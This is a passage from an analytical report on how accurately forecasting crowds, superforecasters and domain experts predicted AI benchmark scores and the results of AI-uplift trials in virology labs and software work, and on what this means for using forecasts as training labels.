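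The interface's limit doesn't explain the MATH forecast as easily. A bell curve centered on 12.7% with a standard deviation of 10 points still gives only about a 1 in 12,000 chance of a score of 50.3% or more. Lifland reached a similar conclusion about his own forecasts in a comment on *AI Forecasting One Year In*. He thought there was a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but a 90% chance that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The limit also doesn't explain why Hypermind's median for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, lower than the 74.2% that Steinhardt got by combining two existing models.

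Low pay may also have contributed to the underprediction. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four years, which came to about $20 per participant per question. But Steinhardt also paid around $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. They used a tool that did not limit the width of their distribution. They put the chance of a score above 50.3% by then at only about one in four, and Minerva reached that score in 2022.

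A participant in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT offered other explanations in a comment on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. He thought that Hypermind's forecasters knew less about the subject, and that showing them the current scores had probably anchored the less informed ones to low numbers. Nobody tested this. Anchoring fits the MATH and MMLU errors, but it doesn't explain why the same crowd expected too much progress on altered images.

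He also asked whether some of the forecasts for 2023 were left over from 2021. Old forecasts could have lowered the MMLU median, but they can't have made up most of the MATH forecasts, because the MATH median for 2023 had already risen from 21% to 64.1%.

The same participant had declined to forecast MMLU because he had known GPT-4's score for months before OpenAI published it. Other people with advance access presumably faced similar constraints. This is a problem for using public forecasts as labels, since the people who know most about the next model may be less free than others to forecast its results.

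### Grading forecasts with a later forecast

Steinhardt also wanted to compare these crowds with the XPT's participants, who had forecast MATH and MMLU scores for 2024 and 2030 but not for 2023. The 2024 results did not exist yet, so he substituted the median Metaculus forecasts for June 2024 as of August 2, 2023, which were 88.9% for MATH and 90.2% for MMLU.

He then looked at each group's 95th percentile, the score it gave only a 5% chance of being exceeded. According to Metaculus, the chance of exceeding the superforecasters' figure was about 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU. For the AI experts' figure, it was 15% and 30%. For the figure in Steinhardt's own 2024 forecast for MATH, it was 7%.

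Overall, he ranked Metaculus and himself highest, followed by the XPT's experts, the XPT's superforecasters, and Hypermind's forecasters. He called the last group superforecasters too, but Hypermind's contest was apparently open to anyone who signed up, so its results are weak evidence about people with a proven forecasting record.

Using a later forecast was reasonable, because Metaculus' users had seen another year of progress. With enough new information, a forecast can become almost as good as an outcome. The final median forecast for 2023 on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6%, close to the actual score of 86.4%, probably because GPT-4's score was already public. But in August 2023, the June 2024 deadline was still almost 11 months away. If Metaculus' users expected too much progress, the method would have made cautious forecasters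 look worse than they were. It may also have favored Steinhardt, who had adjusted his 2023 forecast for MATH toward the Metaculus median and tended to agree with Metaculus' users.

Still, outcomes later supported Steinhardt's ordering of the two XPT groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) also ranked the experts above the superforecasters on both benchmarks. In the XPT's opening stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, because they had not taken Minerva into account. Steinhardt noted that the experts might simply have heard about Minerva in time, which could explain some of their advantage.

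### The scores in 2024 and 2025

Steinhardt's LessWrong posts (as jsteinhardt), which run to March 2025, include no evaluation of the 2024 forecasts, but published scores are enough to judge the original ones. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 76.6% on MATH in OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public table of benchmark results. This was more than twice the 31% that Hypermind's forecasters had expected in 2021, and other developers may have scored higher by the deadline.

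By mid-2025, OpenAI was reporting 98.2% on a 500-problem version of MATH and 93.3% on MMLU. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters had expected 52% on MATH. Metaculus' median forecasts from July 2022 were 88% for MATH and 93% for MMLU, so its crowd was about 10 points too low on MATH but almost exactly right on MMLU.

Much of the late gain on MATH came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 scored 96.4% on MATH, about 20 points more than GPT-4o, but beat it by only about 5 points on MMLU. As with Minerva, a change in method raised MATH scores more than MMLU scores.

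## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its 2025 scoring

The Forecasting Research Institute selected the participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and about half were superforecasters. Participants forecast scores on the AI benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, as well as the growth of green technology, the use of nuclear weapons and the chance of human extinction. Anyone could join Hypermind's contest, so the XPT is a much more direct test of how well superforecasters predict AI progress.

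### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while the institute's 2025 report counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had done well in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. The experts typically worked in universities, research labs or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). In a survey after the tournament, 59 experts answered a question about human-level AI, and Hadshar counts 23 of them as AI specialists. But during the tournament itself, only five AI experts answered one question about the arrival of human-level AI and nine answered another, compared with about 30 superforecasters on each.

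Participants first made forecasts on their own. The organizers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups. After these groups had discussed the questions, the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for more debate. The tournament had four stages, and participants could revise their forecasts until October 31.

Each team also wrote a summary of its main arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded accurate forecasts, and its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for people who wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other participants' forecasts well. The organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

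*The Returns to Science* counts 59 questions in the tournament, while the institute's 2025 scoring counts 172, probably because many questions asked for separate forecasts for several dates. Either way, participants had a lot of forecasts to make, and a reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who finished may have been unusually interested in the subject.

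### The AI results

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the results concerned AI capabilities, and each group had given them the following probabilities.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
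| Best QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is an annual competition for the world's best high school mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, three years after the XPT began.

For questions with a numerical answer, participants gave several percentiles of their forecast instead of a single probability. A 75th percentile of 65%, for example, means a 75% chance that the best score will be 65% or lower. Drawing a straight line between percentiles gives an estimate of the probability of a particular result. If the same forecaster's 95th percentile is 85%, a score of 80% lies three-quarters of the way between the two, at about her 90th percentile, so she gave a score of at least 80% about a 10% chance. The superforecasters' 9.3% for MATH is most naturally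 read as the chance they gave to a score at least as high as the actual one.

On this reading, the three benchmark results were above what superforecasters expected but within the range they thought 90% likely. Hypermind's forecasters did worse in 2022, when the MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside their ranges. The QuALITY result was only slightly above the middle of the XPT experts' forecast. Only the superforecasters' Olympiad forecast gave the actual result less than a 5% chance.

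Forecasts of spending on AI were also low. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably cost around $60 million to train, though estimates vary widely.

### How the superforecasters' MATH forecast changed

The superforecasters' final forecasts were much better than their first ones. In the opening stage, their 95th percentile for the MATH benchmark in 2024 was 55%, far below the score GPT-4o reached that May.

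Metaculus users gave only about a 25% chance that the score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so by the end of the tournament that percentile must have been above 88.9%, the Metaculus median forecast in August 2023.

A developer who collected labels in the opening stage would have trained a model on far less accurate forecasts than one who waited until October. But it is hard to tell how much the discussions helped, because Minerva's result came out early in the tournament and superforecasters could have changed their forecasts just from reading the news. Participants' views on AI risk changed much less during the same months, which suggests that a surprising result persuaded people more than arguments did.

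Discussion did bring the superforecasters closer together on other AI questions. Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of their forecasts fell during the tournament by 38% on when advanced AI would arrive and by 42% on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Among AI experts, the standard deviation rose by 35% on the first question and 207% on the second, though one person changing their forecast can shift it a lot in a sample of five or nine people.

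Someone choosing the panel whose members agreed more with each other would have picked the superforecasters, who gave all four AI results a lower probability than the other group did.

### How surprising the results were

If the four AI questions were unrelated, the superforecasters' chance of all four results would be

$$0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023 \approx 0.000031$$

or about 1 in 32,000. The experts' chance would be about 1 in 500.

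But the questions are related, because a better AI model is likely to do better on all four tests. In the extreme case, one cause determines all four results, and the chance of all four equals the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The table also shows an intermediate case, from a standard bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of questions.

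| Relation between the questions | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 33 |
| Fully correlated | 1 in 43 | 1 in 12 |

The experts do better in every row, by a factor of 65 if the questions are unrelated and about 4 if they are fully correlated.

These numbers still make the forecasters look worse than they were. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see one result in ten land in the top tenth of her range. Over many questions, her probabilities for "a result at least this high" will be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, with an average of 50%. A fairer test is how often such a forecaster would average as little as the superforecasters' 9.7% on four questions. If the questions are unrelated and her probabilities add up to *s*, which is at most 1 here, the chance of a total that low or lower on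 *n* questions is

$$\frac{s^n}{n!}$$

For the superforecasters, *s* is 0.389, so the chance is 0.389⁴/24, or about 0.1%. For the experts, the chance is 3.9%. If the questions are fully correlated, they count as one question, and the chance equals the average probability, which is 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

The Olympiad result deserves less weight than the others. The XPT asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so the institute could score the question only once that happened. If AI had failed in 2025, the question would have stayed open. Forecasts that put a milestone too late can be shown wrong as soon as it is reached, but many that put it too early can't be shown wrong yet because their predicted dates haven't passed. An early round of scoring will therefore find more underprediction on such questions than a later one.

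Benchmark questions with fixed deadlines don't have this problem, so it is worth repeating the calculation without the Olympiad.

| Questions | Group | Chance if unrelated | Chance if fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Superforecasters | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| All four | Domain experts | 3.9% | 24.6% |
| Three benchmarks | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 12.2% |
| Three benchmarks | Domain experts | 12.1% | 30.0% |

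The superforecasters probably shared an error on AI, since their results would be unusual for a calibrated forecaster unless the questions were almost perfectly correlated. The evidence that the experts shared an error is weak, because bad luck with one fast-moving technology could easily explain their results.

The size of the superforecasters' error is much harder to estimate, because four related questions are too little evidence to distinguish a large error from a small one. If the true chances of the four results, as of 2022, averaged 50%, the forecasts were about 40 points too low, which adds 0.16 to the expected Brier score. If they averaged 25%, the forecasts were about 15 points too low, which adds only 0.02.

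### Green technology and overall accuracy

Superforecasters' forecasts for green technology in 2024 don't support the idea that they give low probabilities to AI progress because they expect little change in general.

| Question | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tons a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

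The superforecasters expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, and the experts expected 60 times as much. Both groups also expected hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did. They therefore overestimated progress in green technology, although they underestimated it in AI.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts better on AI and worse on green technology. Some of their success on AI may reflect a general expectation of rapid change instead of better knowledge. A developer who replaced superforecasters with experts in every field would get better labels for AI but worse labels for these green technology questions.

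Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups in the XPT differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either group, even though the experts gave the AI results about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did.

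Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains this partly by the kinds of questions it asked. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 20 unrelated events a 5% chance, there is still a 36% chance that none of them happens. In that case the no-change algorithm, which answers 0% every time, gets a perfect score and beats her. Losing to the algorithm over three years is therefore weak evidence that her probabilities for rare events were wrong.

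The no-change rule would also have failed badly on AI. It would have predicted that the MATH record would stay at Minerva's 50.3% and that AI would not win a gold medal at the Olympiad. Extending the trend would have better predicted the direction of change, but not necessarily its size. At the rate Steinhardt calculated, 2.9 percentage points a month, the MATH record would have reached 100% before the end of 2023. An algorithm's good results across all subjects are therefore no reason to use it for labels about AI.

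The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, roughly the gap between the 50th and 84th percentiles. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but they did not beat the extended trend.

### What participants knew about AI

Several participants blamed the low AI forecasts on a lack of knowledge. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many of the others suspected recent AI progress was hype like the hype that had disappointed people before. He could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. One was mystified by how an AI could ever understand causality. He changed his mind somewhat after McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes.

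McCluskey also thought the organizers spread the discussion over too many questions. They asked him to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged him to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on the main disagreements about AI, such as how suddenly it might go from human to superhuman ability.

Some participants doubted the quality of the panel. One said the organizers had counted him as a superforecaster when he wasn't one, and that only about a third of his group had joined the discussion. Others saw forecasts that made no sense, including a higher chance of an event by 2030 than by 2050. These probably did little damage, because a few absurd answers don't move a median much. It would be a bigger problem if many panelists knew little about AI, because they could all make the same mistake.

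Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described the format as tiring. One spent about 90 minutes on an early forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another wanted to discuss disagreements by voice instead of in comment threads.

McCluskey found the superforecasters' skepticism easy to understand, since someone who followed AI through the news would have seen about 75 years of exaggerated promises. In the team summaries that Hadshar collected, forecasters argued more specifically that gains from making models larger might slow, that developers might run out of training data, and that the last part of the problem might be the hardest. When some forecasters pointed to impressive recent progress, others replied that this gave too much weight to the last few years.

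Some teams also argued that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. They were wrong about MATH and MMLU, where Metaculus' July 2022 medians for 2025 were not too high. By dismissing a more accurate crowd as biased, the superforecasters may have missed a chance to correct their own error.

Another participant, who was skeptical of AI risk, said the worried participants were the ones with only a superficial understanding of machine learning. The experts may have given higher forecasts partly because the organizers had recruited people who already expected rapid progress. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement.

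Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, answered the complaint about poor engagement in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He pointed to a follow-up study in which 22 people with opposing views on AI risk spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. By the end they largely understood each other's arguments, but their views had hardly moved closer together. Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have led them to agree.

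This is a good answer for forecasts of risk, which depend on beliefs about how societies respond to danger, but it is less convincing for benchmark scores. A superforecaster who didn't know about Minerva needed only one fact to improve his MATH forecast, and the large change in the group's range after the opening stage fits that explanation.

Evidence that knowledge of AI improves forecasts is still limited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes from Steinhardt's experiment that machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by its second year, while superforecasters still expected too little progress. But that comparison depends partly on forecasts from Steinhardt's own research group. The XPT may have had few enough AI experts for chance to matter. If experts' probabilities typically differ by 20 points, the average of nine experts is uncertain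 by almost 7 points, more than half of the 12-point gap between the groups on MATH.

### AI forecasts that are still open

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The median superforecaster put the probability at 1%, and the median AI expert put it at 9%.

Another question asks when a single AI system will pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. The same system must also answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. The AI experts' median date was 2046. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and they gave about a 5% chance of it happening before 2035.

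Forecasts of more distant events also depended heavily on how the organizers phrased the question. In the survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median 3.8% chance that "transformative AI", defined as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year, would exist by 2070. When the same survey asked about such growth by 2100 without mentioning AI, the median was only 3%, although the deadline was 30 years later. Among the 23 AI experts, the medians were 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100.

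Growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 can't be lower than the probability for 2070. The medians would have followed this rule if every respondent had, so some respondents contradicted themselves. The survey didn't pay for accuracy, and respondents may have answered quickly. But a developer who used both medians as labels would train a model to give the event a lower probability when the deadline is later.

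## Forecasts of test scores and of trials with people: errors in opposite directions

Most of the forecasts described so far were about test scores, and most were too low. An oracle that assesses AI risk would also need labels for what people can do with AI's help. There is less evidence about forecasts of this kind, but in two randomized trials, forecasters expected AI to help people much more than it did.

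### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments, and it excludes explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that the test measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out an attack. Even experts scored only 21.1% on the questions that don't require images.

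The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One question was when an AI system would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on a virology test, and most respondents expected this after 2030. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. By April 2025, researchers had found that OpenAI's o3 could already match a group of top virologists, so most respondents' forecasts were more than five years too late.

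Part of this error may have come from overestimating the virologists. To predict when AI will beat a team of experts, a forecaster has to estimate how well the team will do, and someone who guessed too high would have put the date too late even with a perfect forecast of AI's score. There was little data on how well such a team would do. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant for a study of how a group of experts performs on the test, but the grant dates from March 2025, after the survey had closed.

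The survey covered thirteen AI capabilities, and most experts expected them between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably reached one more of them, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. As with the Olympiad question in the XPT, scoring forecasts this early can only reveal errors where the predicted date was too late, so these two cases don't show how wrong the whole set of forecasts will be.

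### How a wrong date distorts a risk estimate

The same respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched the top team of virologists in early 2026.

Consider a forecaster who holds both of these views. Let *c* be the chance she gives to AI matching the virologists by early 2026, *r*₁ her estimate of the risk if it does, and *r*₀ her estimate if it doesn't. Her overall estimate should then be

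$$R = c\,r_1 + (1-c)\,r_0$$

Since *r*₀ can't be negative, an overall risk of 0.3% and a conditional risk of 1.5% mean that *c* is at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. If she thinks *c* is 5%, for example, *r*₀ is about 0.24%.

But AI met the condition in April 2025. With *c* equal to 1, the formula gives 1.5%, so by her own reasoning her 0.3% was too low by a factor of five. She could have been right about the biology and still have produced this label, because she was wrong about when AI would meet the condition.

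Training on squared error would barely penalize the mistake, because an error of 1.2 percentage points adds only 0.000144 to the expected Brier score. Outcomes would not reveal it soon either, since such an epidemic would occur about once in 333 years at an annual risk of 0.3% and about once in 67 years at 1.5%.

Replacing the 0.3% with 1.5% may not be right either. A forecaster who expects AI to match the virologists in 2035, but is asked to assume it does so in 2026, may conclude that AI is progressing faster in general than she thought. Some of the increase to 1.5% would then reflect other capabilities she expects to arrive with this one. A model trained on the conditional estimate could learn to attribute too much risk to the test score itself.

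The experts' other answers are hard to reconcile with this one. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. This was slightly lower than their estimate for a good score on the virology test, even though a model can pass a test without enabling anyone to make a virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

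Medians of different answers needn't be consistent, but the experts seem to have treated the test as strong evidence of what AI would enable people to do. A trial in the summer of 2025 measured that more directly.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of tasks like those involved in making a virus. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had safety training and a short course on using language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques.

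The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. They did so for the institute that had run the virology survey. The table gives each group's median forecasts and the ratio between them, which shows how much the group expected AI to help.

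| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The trial's planners had been more optimistic than the forecasters overall. To decide how many participants to recruit, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

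Superforecasters came closest, whereas in the XPT the domain experts were closer on AI benchmarks. In both cases, superforecasters gave lower forecasts than the experts. But the groups were small, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested between them was statistically significant at the 5% level. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time.

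Forecasters clearly expected too many people to succeed with AI. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the 16% that superforecasters predicted, it would have been about 0.4%.

It is much less clear that the forecasters overestimated how much AI helps. The trial had only nine successes in total, too few for a precise estimate of the ratio between the two groups. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.3. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They also pooled the results from all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide range, from 0.74 to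 2.62.

Much of the error came from overestimating novices, with or without AI. If forecasters had known the true success rate without AI and applied their predicted ratio of success with AI to success without it, they would have predicted about 15% for the AI group instead of 27%. That difference accounts for about 12 of the 22 percentage points of error.

The virologists' forecasts of both success rates were the furthest off, but the ratio between them, 1.3, was the closest to the pooled estimate. This may be partly because a group that expects 30% to succeed without help has less room to forecast a large multiple. Even so, a developer who wants labels for how much AI helps might choose a different panel from one who wants labels for how many people succeed.

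Requiring people to complete all three tasks also magnifies small forecasting errors. If the tasks were independent and people had a 40% chance at each, 6.4% would complete all three. At 50% each, 12.5% would, and at 65%, 27.5% would. So a forecaster who was 10 points too high on each task could give an overall forecast nearly twice the true rate. The actual tasks weren't equally hard, but the same thing happens whenever success requires several steps.

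The result would have looked better for AI on a less demanding measure. Participants with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. On one core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. Forecasters who expected AI to be useful may have been right, even if they were wrong about whether it would enable people to finish in eight weeks.

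### What the trial did to risk estimates

Parry and colleagues also asked for the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined as one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, even though o3's score on the virology test had been public for months. The earlier experts had said that such a score would mean a risk of 1.5%. The panels and definitions differed, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone departed from their own conditional forecast. But a developer would have had two labels, differing by a factor of five, for nearly the same question.

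Individual answers varied far more than that. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more.

After learning the results of the trial, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their risk estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Their median estimate was 0.7% for a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Evidence that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in a laboratory would therefore have worried this panel less than a good test score had worried the earlier one. An oracle trained on both sets of labels might learn to treat the test score as more alarming.

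### A trial with experienced programmers

As in the laboratory trial, people expected too much from AI in a study by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. In this study, 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI tools.

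Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. The 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, and the 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones. The correlation between how long they expected a task to take and how long it took was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and after finishing, they still believed that it had saved them 20% of their time.

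Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, so they already knew much of the information the AI tools could provide. The projects were large, and the tools lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors had. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

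The slowdown was measured in one trial with 16 people, and its size is uncertain. METR (2026), the research organization that ran the trial, gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more working time. In August 2025, METR started a larger experiment with newer AI tools. Among ten programmers who returned from the original trial, AI cut working time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. Among 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

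METR considers this very weak evidence about the size of the change and thinks the true benefit is probably larger. Some programmers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, so the experiment probably missed the people and tasks that benefited most. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made it harder to recruit people who would have to give up their AI tools.

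The programmers' original forecast of 24% lies well inside the new interval for those who returned, so they may have been early rather than wrong. If so, the label "AI saves experienced programmers a quarter of their time" was badly wrong in the spring of 2025 but could have been about right a year later. A developer who left the date off such a label would lose much of the information needed to judge whether it is true.

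### Why the errors might have opposite signs

Some of the difference comes from what the questions measure. Benchmark questions are usually about the best score that any AI system achieves. If each of five developers independently has a 20% chance of reaching some score by a deadline, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them does. Forecasters who think of a typical model will therefore tend to answer too low. Trials with people measure how the average participant does with particular tools in a limited time, so one outstanding result has little effect on the average.

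People also have to turn the AI's answers into finished work. A wrong answer on a test loses one mark, but wrong advice early in a project can ruin everything that depends on it. The novices in the laboratory often couldn't recognize bad advice, and the programmers, who could, had to spend time checking and correcting it.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for such mistakes in the laboratory participants' conversations with AI. One core task began with choosing the right materials and method, which required no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, but according to their notebooks, only 29 of them used a workable combination in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather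 than 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given bad advice on something they should have been good at, so lack of practical skill was not the only barrier.

Manual skill alone may not explain the gap between tests and practice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on computer-based biology tasks. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants had to decide for themselves what to ask over several weeks, and many didn't make full use of the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But more use alone might not have helped, because people who used AI more didn't succeed more often at the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

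The overestimates may also have little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues point out that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments too. In biology, overestimating people's abilities could have contributed to errors in both directions, since it would lead forecasters to expect virologists to be hard to beat on a test and novices to do well in a laboratory. It can't explain the error in forecasts of the programmers' trial, which compared the same people's work with and without AI.

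Timing may also explain the opposite errors. Forecasters made their predictions about the laboratory trial after AI had beaten expectations on many tests, and some may have tried to correct for their earlier caution. Nobody asked one panel to forecast a test score and a trial at the same time, so the evidence can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the kind of question.

Opposite errors can cancel in a forecast of risk. Suppose forecasters give AI a 10% chance of gaining some dangerous ability by a certain date, and a 30% chance of causing harm if it does. Their overall estimate of the risk is 3%. If the true chances are 60% and 5%, the overall risk is also 3%, so the label is right although both parts are badly wrong. But once AI has the ability, only the second error remains, and the forecasters would put the risk at 30% when it is really 5%. Raising every AI forecast to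 make up for underprediction would also overstate the risk, because it would raise estimates that were already too high.

Two trials are too few to show that forecasters always overestimate practical effects. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory study, argued in a post for METR (2026) that such trials might underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because people are slow to learn how to use it and developers may need months to build useful tools around a new model. The laboratory study also tested only whether AI helps novices. Helping a team of experts is a different threat and would be harder to study.

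Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants. After forecasters learned the 2025 result, their median prediction for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. If better advice matters as much as the reanalysis suggests, these predictions could be too low, even though the same forecasters' predictions for the 2025 models were far too high.

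## Forecasts of progress in 2025 and 2026: an open survey and an expert panel

Two exercises show how much forecasters had adjusted by 2025, after several years of being surprised by AI progress. In an open survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI, the median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly close to the results. In June 2025, the institute that ran the XPT started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Its members still underestimated progress on some of the hardest tasks.

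### Benchmark scores in the AI Digest survey

AI Digest asked 421 people where AI would stand at the end of 2025, about a year ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
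| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

On RE-Bench, 0 means no improvement on the starting code and 1 matches human experts. The other scores are percentages of tasks solved.

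On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the forecasts were 6.6 points too low on average. Without Cybench, they were about 2 points too low. Hypermind's forecasts for MATH in 2022 were 37.6 points too low, over a slightly shorter period.

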